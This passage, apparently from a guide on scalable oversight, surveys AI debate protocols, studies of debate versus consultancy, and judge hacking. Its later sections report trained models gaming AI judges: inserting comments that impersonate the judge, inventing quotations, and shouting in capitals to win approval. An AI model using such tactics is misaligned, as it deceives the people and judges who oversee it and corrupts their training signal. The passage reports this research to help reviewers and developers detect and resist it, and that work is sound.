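A lot of expertise may be like this. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove to a layperson through steps she can check. They suggest looking for ways to decide whether to trust what a model has learned from its data, instead of having it defend each answer. For a reviewer, the nearest practical equivalent is a track record. To check whether an AI system can recognise faulty welds from photographs, for example, she can test it on photographs of welds that someone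 has since cut open. The results are some evidence of how well it will judge new welds of the same kind, but much weaker evidence of how well it will judge welds in a new alloy.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to counter obfuscation is to accept only arguments written out in full. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) build on cross-examination of a full list of steps and allow some steps to be human judgments. They prove that the honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

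They imagine an AI system reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, which is a matter of judgment. The system records every decision and the text it relied on. For one study, it estimates a 75% chance that a person would call the study clearly flawed. Its opponent can challenge this estimate, and people then rate the study. The system wins if close to 75% of them call it clearly flawed, and otherwise the opponent wins.

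The method works against obfuscation because a liar has to expand every difficult part. Someone who denied that RSA-2048 has factors would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and no such record could exist. But an honest debater also has to produce a complete record that a careful person could check given enough time. For a change to a computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

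 The debaters must also be able to predict human judgments accurately, and the result mustn't depend too heavily on small errors in them.

The number of judgments doesn't grow with the length of the record, but with the constants in the published protocol for variable human judgments, settling one disputed step would take millions of ratings even in the most favourable cases. A practical version might need far fewer, because people who write proofs of this kind rarely try to keep such constants low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do when the full argument is too long for anyone to write.

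### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) still splits claims into parts, but the opponent no longer has to find the false one. Alice, the prover, splits her claim, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then pick a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that part, and a person judges the last one. If Alice got the direction right, she gains points according to how far off Bob was. She also gains points for correctly predicting how his estimates will conflict from one round to the next.

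Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts. One part is false, but neither debater knows which, so Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part at random, it is probably true, and Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that part in the same way, he can keep his error to about one point. Her rewards shrink because she can't find the flaw in her own argument any better than he can.

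An honest Alice can also have difficulty defending a true claim. Suppose her claim depends on 100 parts, all of them true. Bob can say that exactly one part is false and that each part is equally likely to be false. His estimate for each part is then off by only one percentage point, but he gives the whole claim a zero chance of being true. The protocol therefore needs a stable decomposition. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the parts. When all 100 parts are necessary, ρ is 100, and the protocol works well only if ρ is small.

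Alice must also know the answer to every part that might come up. If she can find only unstable splits, the protocol rejects her argument even when her claim is true. The paper presents this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when the split is unstable.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions. Training should lead Alice to answer nearly all of them correctly, but the judge could still pick the wrong side on any particular one. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, and in the proof he can use an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of parts. For ten parts, one factor in that amount already exceeds a billion, so each split can have only a few parts.

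An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version includes their correction.

### When two thirds of the papers agree

Also in 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the split is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with odds that depend on how the parts combine, and the debate continues with that part. Bob has to understand the structure of the argument but doesn't need to know which part is false.

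Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that the judge will accept if most of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice has misreported at least 17. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. If she instead says that 50 papers qualify and the claim is false, she may have misreported only one, which would give Bob a 1 in 50 chance.

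Checking a paper can itself be a large job. Suppose Alice supports her verdict on each of the 99 papers with 99 smaller claims, and each of those with 99 more, and that the majority decides at each level. The argument then ends in 99³ = 970,299 small claims. In each run of the debate, Bob picks one part at each of the three levels, and the judge checks only the small claim he reaches.

| | Alice says two thirds are true at every level | Alice says 50 of 99 are true at every level |
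|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a false claim in one run | At least 1 in 64 | May be 1 in 125,000 |
| Runs for a 95% chance of catching it | 191 | About 374,000 |

If Alice relies on two thirds of the claims at every level, 191 small judgments from random runs are enough to bring the chance of missing a flaw below 5%, because (63/64)¹⁹¹ is just under 0.05. If she relies on only 50 of 99, random runs take about three times as much effort as checking all 125,000 of her small claims.

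In general, a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ per run, where d is the number of levels and ρ is 4 for the two-thirds majority and 50 for the bare majority. This bound holds for every question, even in the worst case, and Bob can follow the same procedure whatever Alice does. The guarantee is therefore stronger than that of prover-estimator debate, which holds on average.

The guarantee assumes that the judge's final judgments are right. As with the conference schedule, even rare mistakes would add up over 191 runs, so she should repeat any check that fails.

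Alice also loses a run if she is caught misreporting any paper, even if the main claim is true. That rule may be good for training her, but a reviewer who only wants to know whether the claim holds can be more forgiving. Suppose the reviewer reads 20 of the 66 papers, chosen at random, and finds one that doesn't qualify. If 17 or more of the 66 were bad, the chance of finding one or none would be less than 1%. The reviewer can reasonably accept that most of the 99 papers support the claim, and ask Alice to correct her list.

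Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If the argument has d levels, every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the judge may be wrong with probability at most ε, she needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgments. For three levels with ρ = 4 and a 5% chance of error, she needs at least 58. This holds even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the whole argument.

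The proof assumes that the small claims at the bottom are all different and that human judgment is a black box, meaning that a protocol can use people's answers to questions but not how they reach them. Mathematicians know much more powerful methods for checking computations whose code they can inspect. Li and colleagues find it implausible that these methods would carry over to human judgment, but they think relaxing the black-box assumption in some other way might lead to better protocols.

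### Has anyone solved the problem?

Irving helped write both the 2023 and the 2025 protocols, but he told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." Once AI systems do work that people can't reliably supervise, he thinks there is a good chance, though no certainty, that other kinds of scalable oversight will have the same problem, including amplification and constitutional AI, in which an AI system judges outputs against written principles. In amplification, for instance, a person might split a question into parts that the AI system can't answer, and nobody could tell this split from a good one without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

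He also said that today's models lose accuracy after a few turns of arguing back and forth. If so, an experiment in which current models fail to produce obfuscated arguments wouldn't be very reassuring.

The case for the newer protocols is that they show exactly when debate can avoid the problem. Li and colleagues argue that requiring stable arguments is natural wherever people make imprecise judgments, because people should distrust a conclusion that a single misjudgment could overturn. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests proving mathematical sub-claims, which do depend on every step, in Lean and using debate for the rest.

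These positions are compatible. The protocols work for arguments that can tolerate some error, provided the debaters know the answers to the parts. They don't help with a true claim whose only known argument is fragile, and the lower bound suggests that better rules alone won't change this. We also don't know how many important questions have stable arguments, or whether the proven results would hold for real AI systems trained under these rules.

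### Warning signs for a reviewer

A reviewer can start by asking how many parts of an argument would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail. If one is enough, and there are more parts than she can check, she learns very little from checking a few and finding them correct.

The judge should also notice how specific the critic's objection is. A critic who says "Step 14 uses the wrong units" has given her something to check. A critic who is fairly sure that the conclusion is wrong, but doubts every step about equally, may be facing an obfuscated argument. She can then ask why the critic doubts the conclusion, because there may be a separate argument against it that is short enough to check, like the fast test that shows RSA-2048 is composite.

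Another sign is that the AI system can't solve problems like the ones its argument depends on. If it says that a large number has no factors in some range, the judge can multiply two large primes herself and ask it to factor the result. If it can't, its failure to find factors of the original number is no evidence that it has none in that range. She can test a claim that a program has no security holes in the same way, by planting one and seeing whether the system finds it.

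None of these signs proves the conclusion false, since honest arguments can show them too. The reviewer can ask for a stronger argument, such as one with several independent lines of evidence, a wider margin or a machine-checked proof of the fragile part.

Sometimes it is easier to change the work than to check all of it. Suppose an AI system drafts a 300-clause contract and claims that nothing in it lets the supplier leave early. One badly placed comma could make that false. Instead of having every clause checked, the reviewer can ask for a new clause saying that the supplier may not leave before a certain date, whatever the rest of the contract says. She then has to read closely only that clause and any others written to override it.

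If nobody can offer stronger support for the claim, the judge should record it as unchecked and note which parts she examined and what the critic suspected. Anyone who relies on the work later will then know not to trust it just because the critic found no flaw.

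## Testing whether hints make judges more accurate

A hint can make a judge more confident without making her more accurate. To measure its effect on accuracy, a tester gives judges questions with known answers and compares how often they are right with and without the hint. The questions can be about planted errors, as in the pilots for unaided judges, or come from exams, logic puzzles and stories the judges haven't read.

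### What to compare a debate with

Suppose a company wants to know whether debates would help its engineers choose between two answers to a technical question. It could assign the engineers and questions at random to five conditions:

| Condition | What the judge gets |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The question and both answers |
| Consultancy | One adviser, who argues for one answer and is right half the time |
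| Two separate advisers | An argument for each answer, with no replies |
| Debate | An argument for each answer, with replies |
| Full access | All the evidence the debaters have |

A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. But the engineers may already know some of the answers, so the company has to measure the *unaided baseline* instead of assuming it is 50%. The scores of judges with full access show how much room there is for improvement. If unaided judges score 60%, judges with full access score 90% and judges who read a debate score 75%, the debates have closed half the gap between the unaided and full-access scores.

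*Consultancy* imitates a bad outcome of training AI systems on human approval, in which a system argues equally well for right and wrong answers. It is an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who always trusts her adviser will be correct only half the time. So even if debate does better than consultancy, it may do no better than having the judge answer without help.

Comparing debate with two separate advisers shows whether the debaters' replies to each other help judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges got 56.7% of the hard questions right with one adviser, 62.0% with two separate advisers and 65.7% with a debate, so more than half of debate's advantage over a single adviser came from hearing both sides.

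### How many judgments are enough

Suppose the company wants to be able to detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 75%. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level), and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (its power). With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.75, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

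judgments. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150 judgments per condition. Because the difference in accuracy is squared, small improvements need much larger tests. Telling 60% from 65% would take nearly 1,500 judgments per condition.

The 150 judgments must also be independent. If 15 engineers judge ten questions each, a few unusually good engineers in one condition could produce the whole difference. If verdicts by the same engineer have a correlation of 0.1, the 150 judgments provide about as much information as 79 independent ones. Collecting many verdicts on the same few questions causes a similar problem.

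Researchers usually report a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions were really equally good. They conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

### Stories the judges hadn't read

The first debate studies of this kind with human judges used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a text to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the full text were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, in case each side needed a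 chance to reply. Judges were again about as accurate with the arguments as without them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates between skilled debaters. They used science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters and chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. Only the debaters could read the story. They could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software highlighted the quotations so the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could comment or ask questions after each round and decide when to stop.

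An invented example shows why verified quotations help so much. Suppose a judge must decide whether a captain in a story turned his ship around because he lost his nerve or because he had secret orders. She can't tell on her own. Then one debater quotes a passage in which the captain opens a sealed letter and tells the pilot to change course. She can understand the passage without special knowledge, and because the quotation is verified, she knows it is in the story. The difficult part was finding the passage, and the debater has done that for her. If the passage is misleading, the opponent can quote what comes next.

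The questions were usually harder than this one, because Michael and colleagues left out those that readers could answer from a sentence or two. But the judges still needed little of the text, and in debates between people they saw an average of 3.5% of the story.

| Who argued | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% of 154 | 74% of 96 |
| GPT-4 | 78% of 87 | 80% of 76 |

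The difference in judges' accuracy between debate and consultancy was statistically significant when people argued (p = 0.04), but not when GPT-4 did. There was no unaided group, but in 91% of the debates the judge began by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' opinions of the questions to estimate that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. If unaided judges would have scored 50%, the human debates closed about 80% of the gap between that and a perfect judge's score.

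The study also scored the judges' confidence. If a judge gave the right answer a probability p and asked for t extra rounds, her score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

A judge who says 50% at the start scores −1. One who puts 90% on an answer scores −0.15 if it is right and −3.32 if it is wrong, before the penalty for extra rounds. The average score was −0.89 for debates between people and −1.24 for consultancies with people. Judges in the consultancies were right 74% of the time, but they would have scored better on average by saying 50% at the start. Some of the loss came from the penalty for extra rounds, and some from judges being too confident when they were wrong.

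GPT-4's good result as a consultant isn't reassuring, because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time, and a more capable AI system might fool them at least as often.

Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges got debates wrong. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply. Requiring a second round would prevent this last mistake.

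The statistics warrant some caution. Only 19 people took part, mostly members of a university debating team, and they served as both debaters and judges. The consultancies also began several months after the debates did, so the two conditions differed in more than the presence of an opponent.

Akbir Khan and colleagues then had language models do the debating, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They again used QuALITY and hid the text from the judges, who were either people or weaker models. Debate helped both kinds of judge, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Letting the judge ask questions made no difference. In a few tests without a hidden text, where the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate did no better than having the model answer the question directly.

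### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared tasks with and without material hidden from the judge, because most reviewers can read the work they are reviewing. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of them, only the debaters saw an article that contained the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models served as judges.

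When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering unaided. Gemma 7B did no better with debate than unaided. But all four judges were most accurate when they could read the article, so debate is a poor substitute for reading the evidence when a reviewer has time to do so.

On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate still beat consultancy, but the comparison with unaided answering depended on the judge:

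| Judge | Debate compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to use the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from debaters that were copies of itself. The two judges of intermediate strength best show how well a weaker judge could supervise a stronger system, and they gained little or nothing from the debates. One possible reason is that developers train models to answer questions much more than to judge debates, so a model may be worse at judging than its general ability suggests.

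The study also tested a more realistic kind of consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it believes. On the tasks with a hidden article, the adviser chose the right answer 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 88% without catching a single mistake. The judges were about as easily convinced when the adviser was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges caught far more of the adviser's wrong choices but rejected somewhat more of the right ones. A company that tests hints on its own reviewers should therefore report their accuracy separately for cases where the adviser was right and where it was wrong.

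### People judging unfamiliar science

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues also used human judges, but gave the debaters no hidden text. In its five experiments, 507 people judged pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as exoplanets and nuclear fusion. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that the United States paid for research and lost interest after concluding that such flights weren't viable.

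Each judge picked a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and picked again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The judges weren't allowed to look anything up.

| What the judges did | Number | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
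| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Voted in threes after a debate, weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The 92 judges in the main experiment answered the same question twice, so the test counts only those who changed their answers. Nineteen went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would happen about three times in a thousand. Carro and colleagues ran many tests, which makes it more likely that at least one appears significant by chance. Correcting for this raised the p-value from about 0.003 to 0.028.

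After consultancy, 16 people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and 18 switched from right to wrong. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. After debates, it rose less, from 58 to 68, although accuracy improved.

The study gives good evidence that debate corrected more mistakes than it caused, but much weaker evidence that an individual judge ended up better than chance. The judges started below 50% accuracy and finished at 57.6% (53 of 92 people). Ninety-two coin tosses would come up heads at least 53 times in about 9% of cases. Some of the rise could also come from people who guessed badly at first and then guessed again. A group that answered twice without reading anything would have shown how much, though guessing again is unlikely to produce a split as uneven as 19 to 4.

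People who began with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, improved the most. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while accuracy among people with the true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

To test whether the correction would carry over, Carro and colleagues had another group read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. Someone who had read about the American ban might be asked about a supersonic aircraft's accident in 2000. This group was right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as judges who answered the debated question. The researchers take this similarity as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the result wasn't significantly better than chance, and the true difference between the two groups could plausibly be 13 to 15 percentage points either way, so the experiment can't show whether it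 does.

Voting was more accurate than a single judge. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence. Accuracy reached 65.3%, compared with 62.5% for ordinary majority votes, a difference of two groups out of 72. Most of the advantage over a single judge therefore comes from having three votes.

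In groups that discussed the question after the debate, 63.0% of members were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it, so discussion did not improve accuracy. For a company that can afford three reviewers, separate votes are cheaper than a meeting and, on this evidence, at least as accurate.

AI models also acted as judges in the same test, and most did not become more accurate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068) and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% (p < 0.01). Many of the models probably knew the relevant facts from training, so they had less to learn from debate.

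To give the models something to correct, Carro and colleagues also instructed them to hold a true or false general belief. On average across both beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. But when Claude Sonnet 4 held a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%, whereas people with false beliefs had improved. Because the models had been told what to believe, they may have been following instructions rather than weighing the arguments. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than panels of three. Since AI judges and people can respond differently, a company that tests debate on AI judges to save money can't assume that the results will hold for its human reviewers, or vice versa.

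In the supersonic debate, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The judges couldn't confirm this, so they had to decide which story was more plausible. A reviewer who can look up Concorde has a much better hint and might be right far more often.

### When the critic is no better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026 by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, tests a setup closer to code review. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. Another copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, which can see the whole problem and solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

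Because the share of correct solutions varied, Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 combines the share of incorrect solutions that a judge rejects with the share of her rejections that are correct. It does the same for correct solutions and her approvals, then averages the two scores. If 90 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 90% accurate, but she scores 0.95 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.47.

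The researchers tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. In three pairs, debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, in which the proposer argued without a critic. In those pairs, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected changed little. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairs.

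The pairs that gained accuracy were those in which the critic was better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less once there was a critic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what each side had said.

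This complicates Leike's principle that checking is easier than producing. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at judging solutions than at finding them, solving 60–74% of the problems but judging solutions correctly 76–91% of the time. Two of the judges still gained nothing from its criticism, since a critic helps only if it is better at checking than the judge.

A company can test both conditions before it relies on an AI critic. It can have the critic and the company's reviewers separately classify the same old solutions as correct or incorrect, then compare the results. It can then give the reviewers some of the critic's comments and ask them to write down how they checked each one. We can't tell which condition matters more, because there are only five pairs of models and both conditions fail in the same two.

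Argument after the critic's opening statement made hardly any difference. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94–99% of cases. One reason may be that a good opening statement on these tasks can include something the judge can test, such as an input on which the program fails, and that leaves little to argue about. Replies may matter more when the critic's objection is open to dispute.

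### Letting the advisers change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues dropped the rule that debaters must defend their answers. Instead, two AI advisers who disagree look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them. After each turn, either may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives her own answer.

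The researchers tested this using 620 very hard multiple-choice questions where two advisers had disagreed and exactly one was right. Two small models served as judges.

| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate advisers | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate raised accuracy by almost 30 points by narrowing the choice to two answers, but on average it did not help these judges choose between the two. The unaided judge had to choose among all the options, while a judge who had heard the debate knew which two the advisers favoured. One of those two was always right, so tossing a coin between them would have scored 50%.

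Disagreement resolution did better, though the judges contributed little to the result. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues report, the judge then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. The 62.1% score therefore mostly reflects how often the advisers persuaded each other of the right answer. In each pair, one adviser was right more often on every set of questions. A judge who knew which one could have ignored the discussion, always followed that adviser, and scored 64.6%.

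When both advisers settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, no one is left to tell the judge about the flaw. Given the accuracy and rate of agreement in this experiment, this must have happened in about a third of cases. The method also assumes that both advisers are honestly looking for the truth. It is probably most useful to a reviewer as a first step, to find the crux. If she can check the crux herself, she should, even if the advisers now agree about it.

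### What each study's judges were missing

A hint has a different job depending on what the judge lacks, which is why the results differ so much.

| What the judge lacked | Studies |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the debaters could see | Parrish and colleagues, Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, three of Kenton and colleagues' tasks |
| Knowledge of the subject | Carro and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues |
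| Skill at solving or checking a problem she could see | The other tasks of Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Jiang and colleagues |
| Time to follow a very long argument | None |

The case for debate is strongest where judges lacked evidence. It should apply best to reviews where a large, fixed record, such as a court file or a set of maintenance logs, contains the answer and both sides can quote from it. It applies less well if one side decides what goes into the record. The judges also had no previous opinions about the stories, whereas a reviewer may have strong opinions about her own company's product.

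The evidence from human judges who lacked knowledge is one significant but modest improvement in accuracy, on short statements that no outside expert had checked. It suggests that hearing an opponent protects a layperson better than questioning a single adviser, but it doesn't show that a layperson can approve specialist work after reading a debate about it.

Debates about visible programs and puzzles helped some AI judges with tasks whose answers a computer could verify. These results are a reasonable guide to reviewing code with a strong critic, but a much weaker guide to judging a research plan or a safety argument, where the judge may be unable to confirm an objection by running a test.

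None of these experiments tested reasoning too long for the judge to follow. The sessions in Michael and colleagues' study averaged about 1,000 words, and the debates in Carro and colleagues' study had at most 600. Debates this short give a dishonest debater little room to hide one false step in a long argument, so good results here aren't evidence that debate works against obfuscated arguments.

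Researchers could test this by giving judges an hour with each of several proofs and engineering reports whose errors took experts months to find, with or without a debate. The AI debaters might remember published corrections, so the best material would be errors that an organisation had found in its own work and never made public.

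## Protecting the judge from misleading hints

In most of the experiments described so far, nobody had trained the debaters to persuade the judge who scored them. A developer who uses debate for training does train the AI system to persuade its judge, and the system can then learn the judge's weaknesses along with the subject. *Judge hacking* means winning the judge's approval by exploiting those weaknesses instead of by being right. The system can do this without intending to deceive her, because training reinforces any behavior that wins debates.

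### Four ways to mislead an engineer

Suppose an engineer has to decide whether a lift's brake can hold a full car, and an AI critic tells her that it can't. The critic might support this with any of four bad hints:

- The brake's test certificate expired in March. This is false, but she doesn't open the certificate.
- The manufacturer recalled a brake last year. This is true, but it was a different model.
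- The brake slipped in two tests. This is also true, but both tests used oily pads that someone has since replaced, and the brake held in forty other tests.
- Any competent engineer can see that this brake is a DISASTER.

The first kind shows up in the judge's notes, which record what the critic told her but not what she looked at. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the rate of invented objections was 0.8–1.7% on logic puzzles and 3.0–10.7% on programming tasks.

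To spot an irrelevant hint, a judge can ask whether her verdict would change if the hint were false. For example, if the hint is that a brake's manufacturer has recalled products, the brake would be no stronger had the manufacturer never recalled anything. A debater can also make a hint seem relevant by shifting the question. In a 2024 study of weak judges, Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about general knowledge that their strongest judge got wrong. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer. In two more, that debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question.

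Selected evidence is harder to notice because each item is correct when checked, as the pixels were when a liar passed off a 5 as an 8. The engineer should be suspicious if all the evidence points one way and she doesn't know how much there was to choose from. Asking for the full list of tests would reveal the other forty.

If the judge has changed her mind but can't name a new fact that changed it, she has probably given in to pressure. She can rewrite the critic's message without the capitals, insults and predictions about what she will decide, which would leave nothing of the fourth hint. Rhetoric and style played a part in only 8% of the debates that judges got wrong in the study by Michael and colleagues. But those debaters were people, who had far less practice against their judges than a trained AI system gets.

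### Convincing explanations that are wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 people check facts using either a language model's explanations or search results. People were faster with the explanations and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing people both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this problem, though they still did no better than with search results.

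AI judges can be persuaded too. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes a test of language models as judges in legal cases, which found statistically significant evidence that advocacy swayed the judge in all 20 set-ups. A judge should respond to a good argument, but being swayed is a fault when it lets the more skilled advocate win with the weaker case.

### Training a model to please an AI judge

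In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), developers train an AI system on another model's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent makes such a judge harder to fool (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

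In the judge-only version, the trained model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a critique for the judge to read with the solution. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The researchers used the right answers only to measure accuracy, except in a third version that rewarded Alice directly for being right.

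| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers: (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6).

What happened after the peak matters more than the two-point gain. With the judge alone, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, her accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task without known answers, a developer would see only the rewards and couldn't tell from their rise when to stop training.

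Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, makes a related criticism of training a model on its own verdicts. Zhou argues that such training wrongly assumes that the model's verdicts track whether answers are right.

Slower learning may explain some of debate's advantage. For stability, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and about half of each batch trained Bob instead of Alice. These differences alone could delay hacking, though they less obviously explain the higher peak. The comparison also rests on only three judge-only runs, four debate runs and one run with known answers.

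The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, the judge was swayed less easily, and Alice's accuracy was nearly as high as with the stronger judge. Her replies had flaws (she too used capitals, and accused Bob), but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

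Gould, Martin and colleagues also found, in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), that extra rounds reduce judge hacking. They imitated training by generating many answers and picking the ones the judge preferred. A fixed critic worked about as well in their tests as one optimised against the proposer, but in DeepMind's preliminary tests, fixed critics did no better than no critic. The two groups used different methods, so it is still unclear whether the critic also needs to be trained.

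It is also somewhat unclear how the opponent helps. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* found that consultancy became less accurate as the adviser grew more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed about the same. But debate was only slightly more accurate than combining the same judge's verdicts on random parts of the image. This suggests that the opponent mainly made the judge harder to exploit and gave it little new information.

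### A critic that learned to shout

Bob learned to make some useful criticisms, such as pointing out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that he used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject Alice's solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

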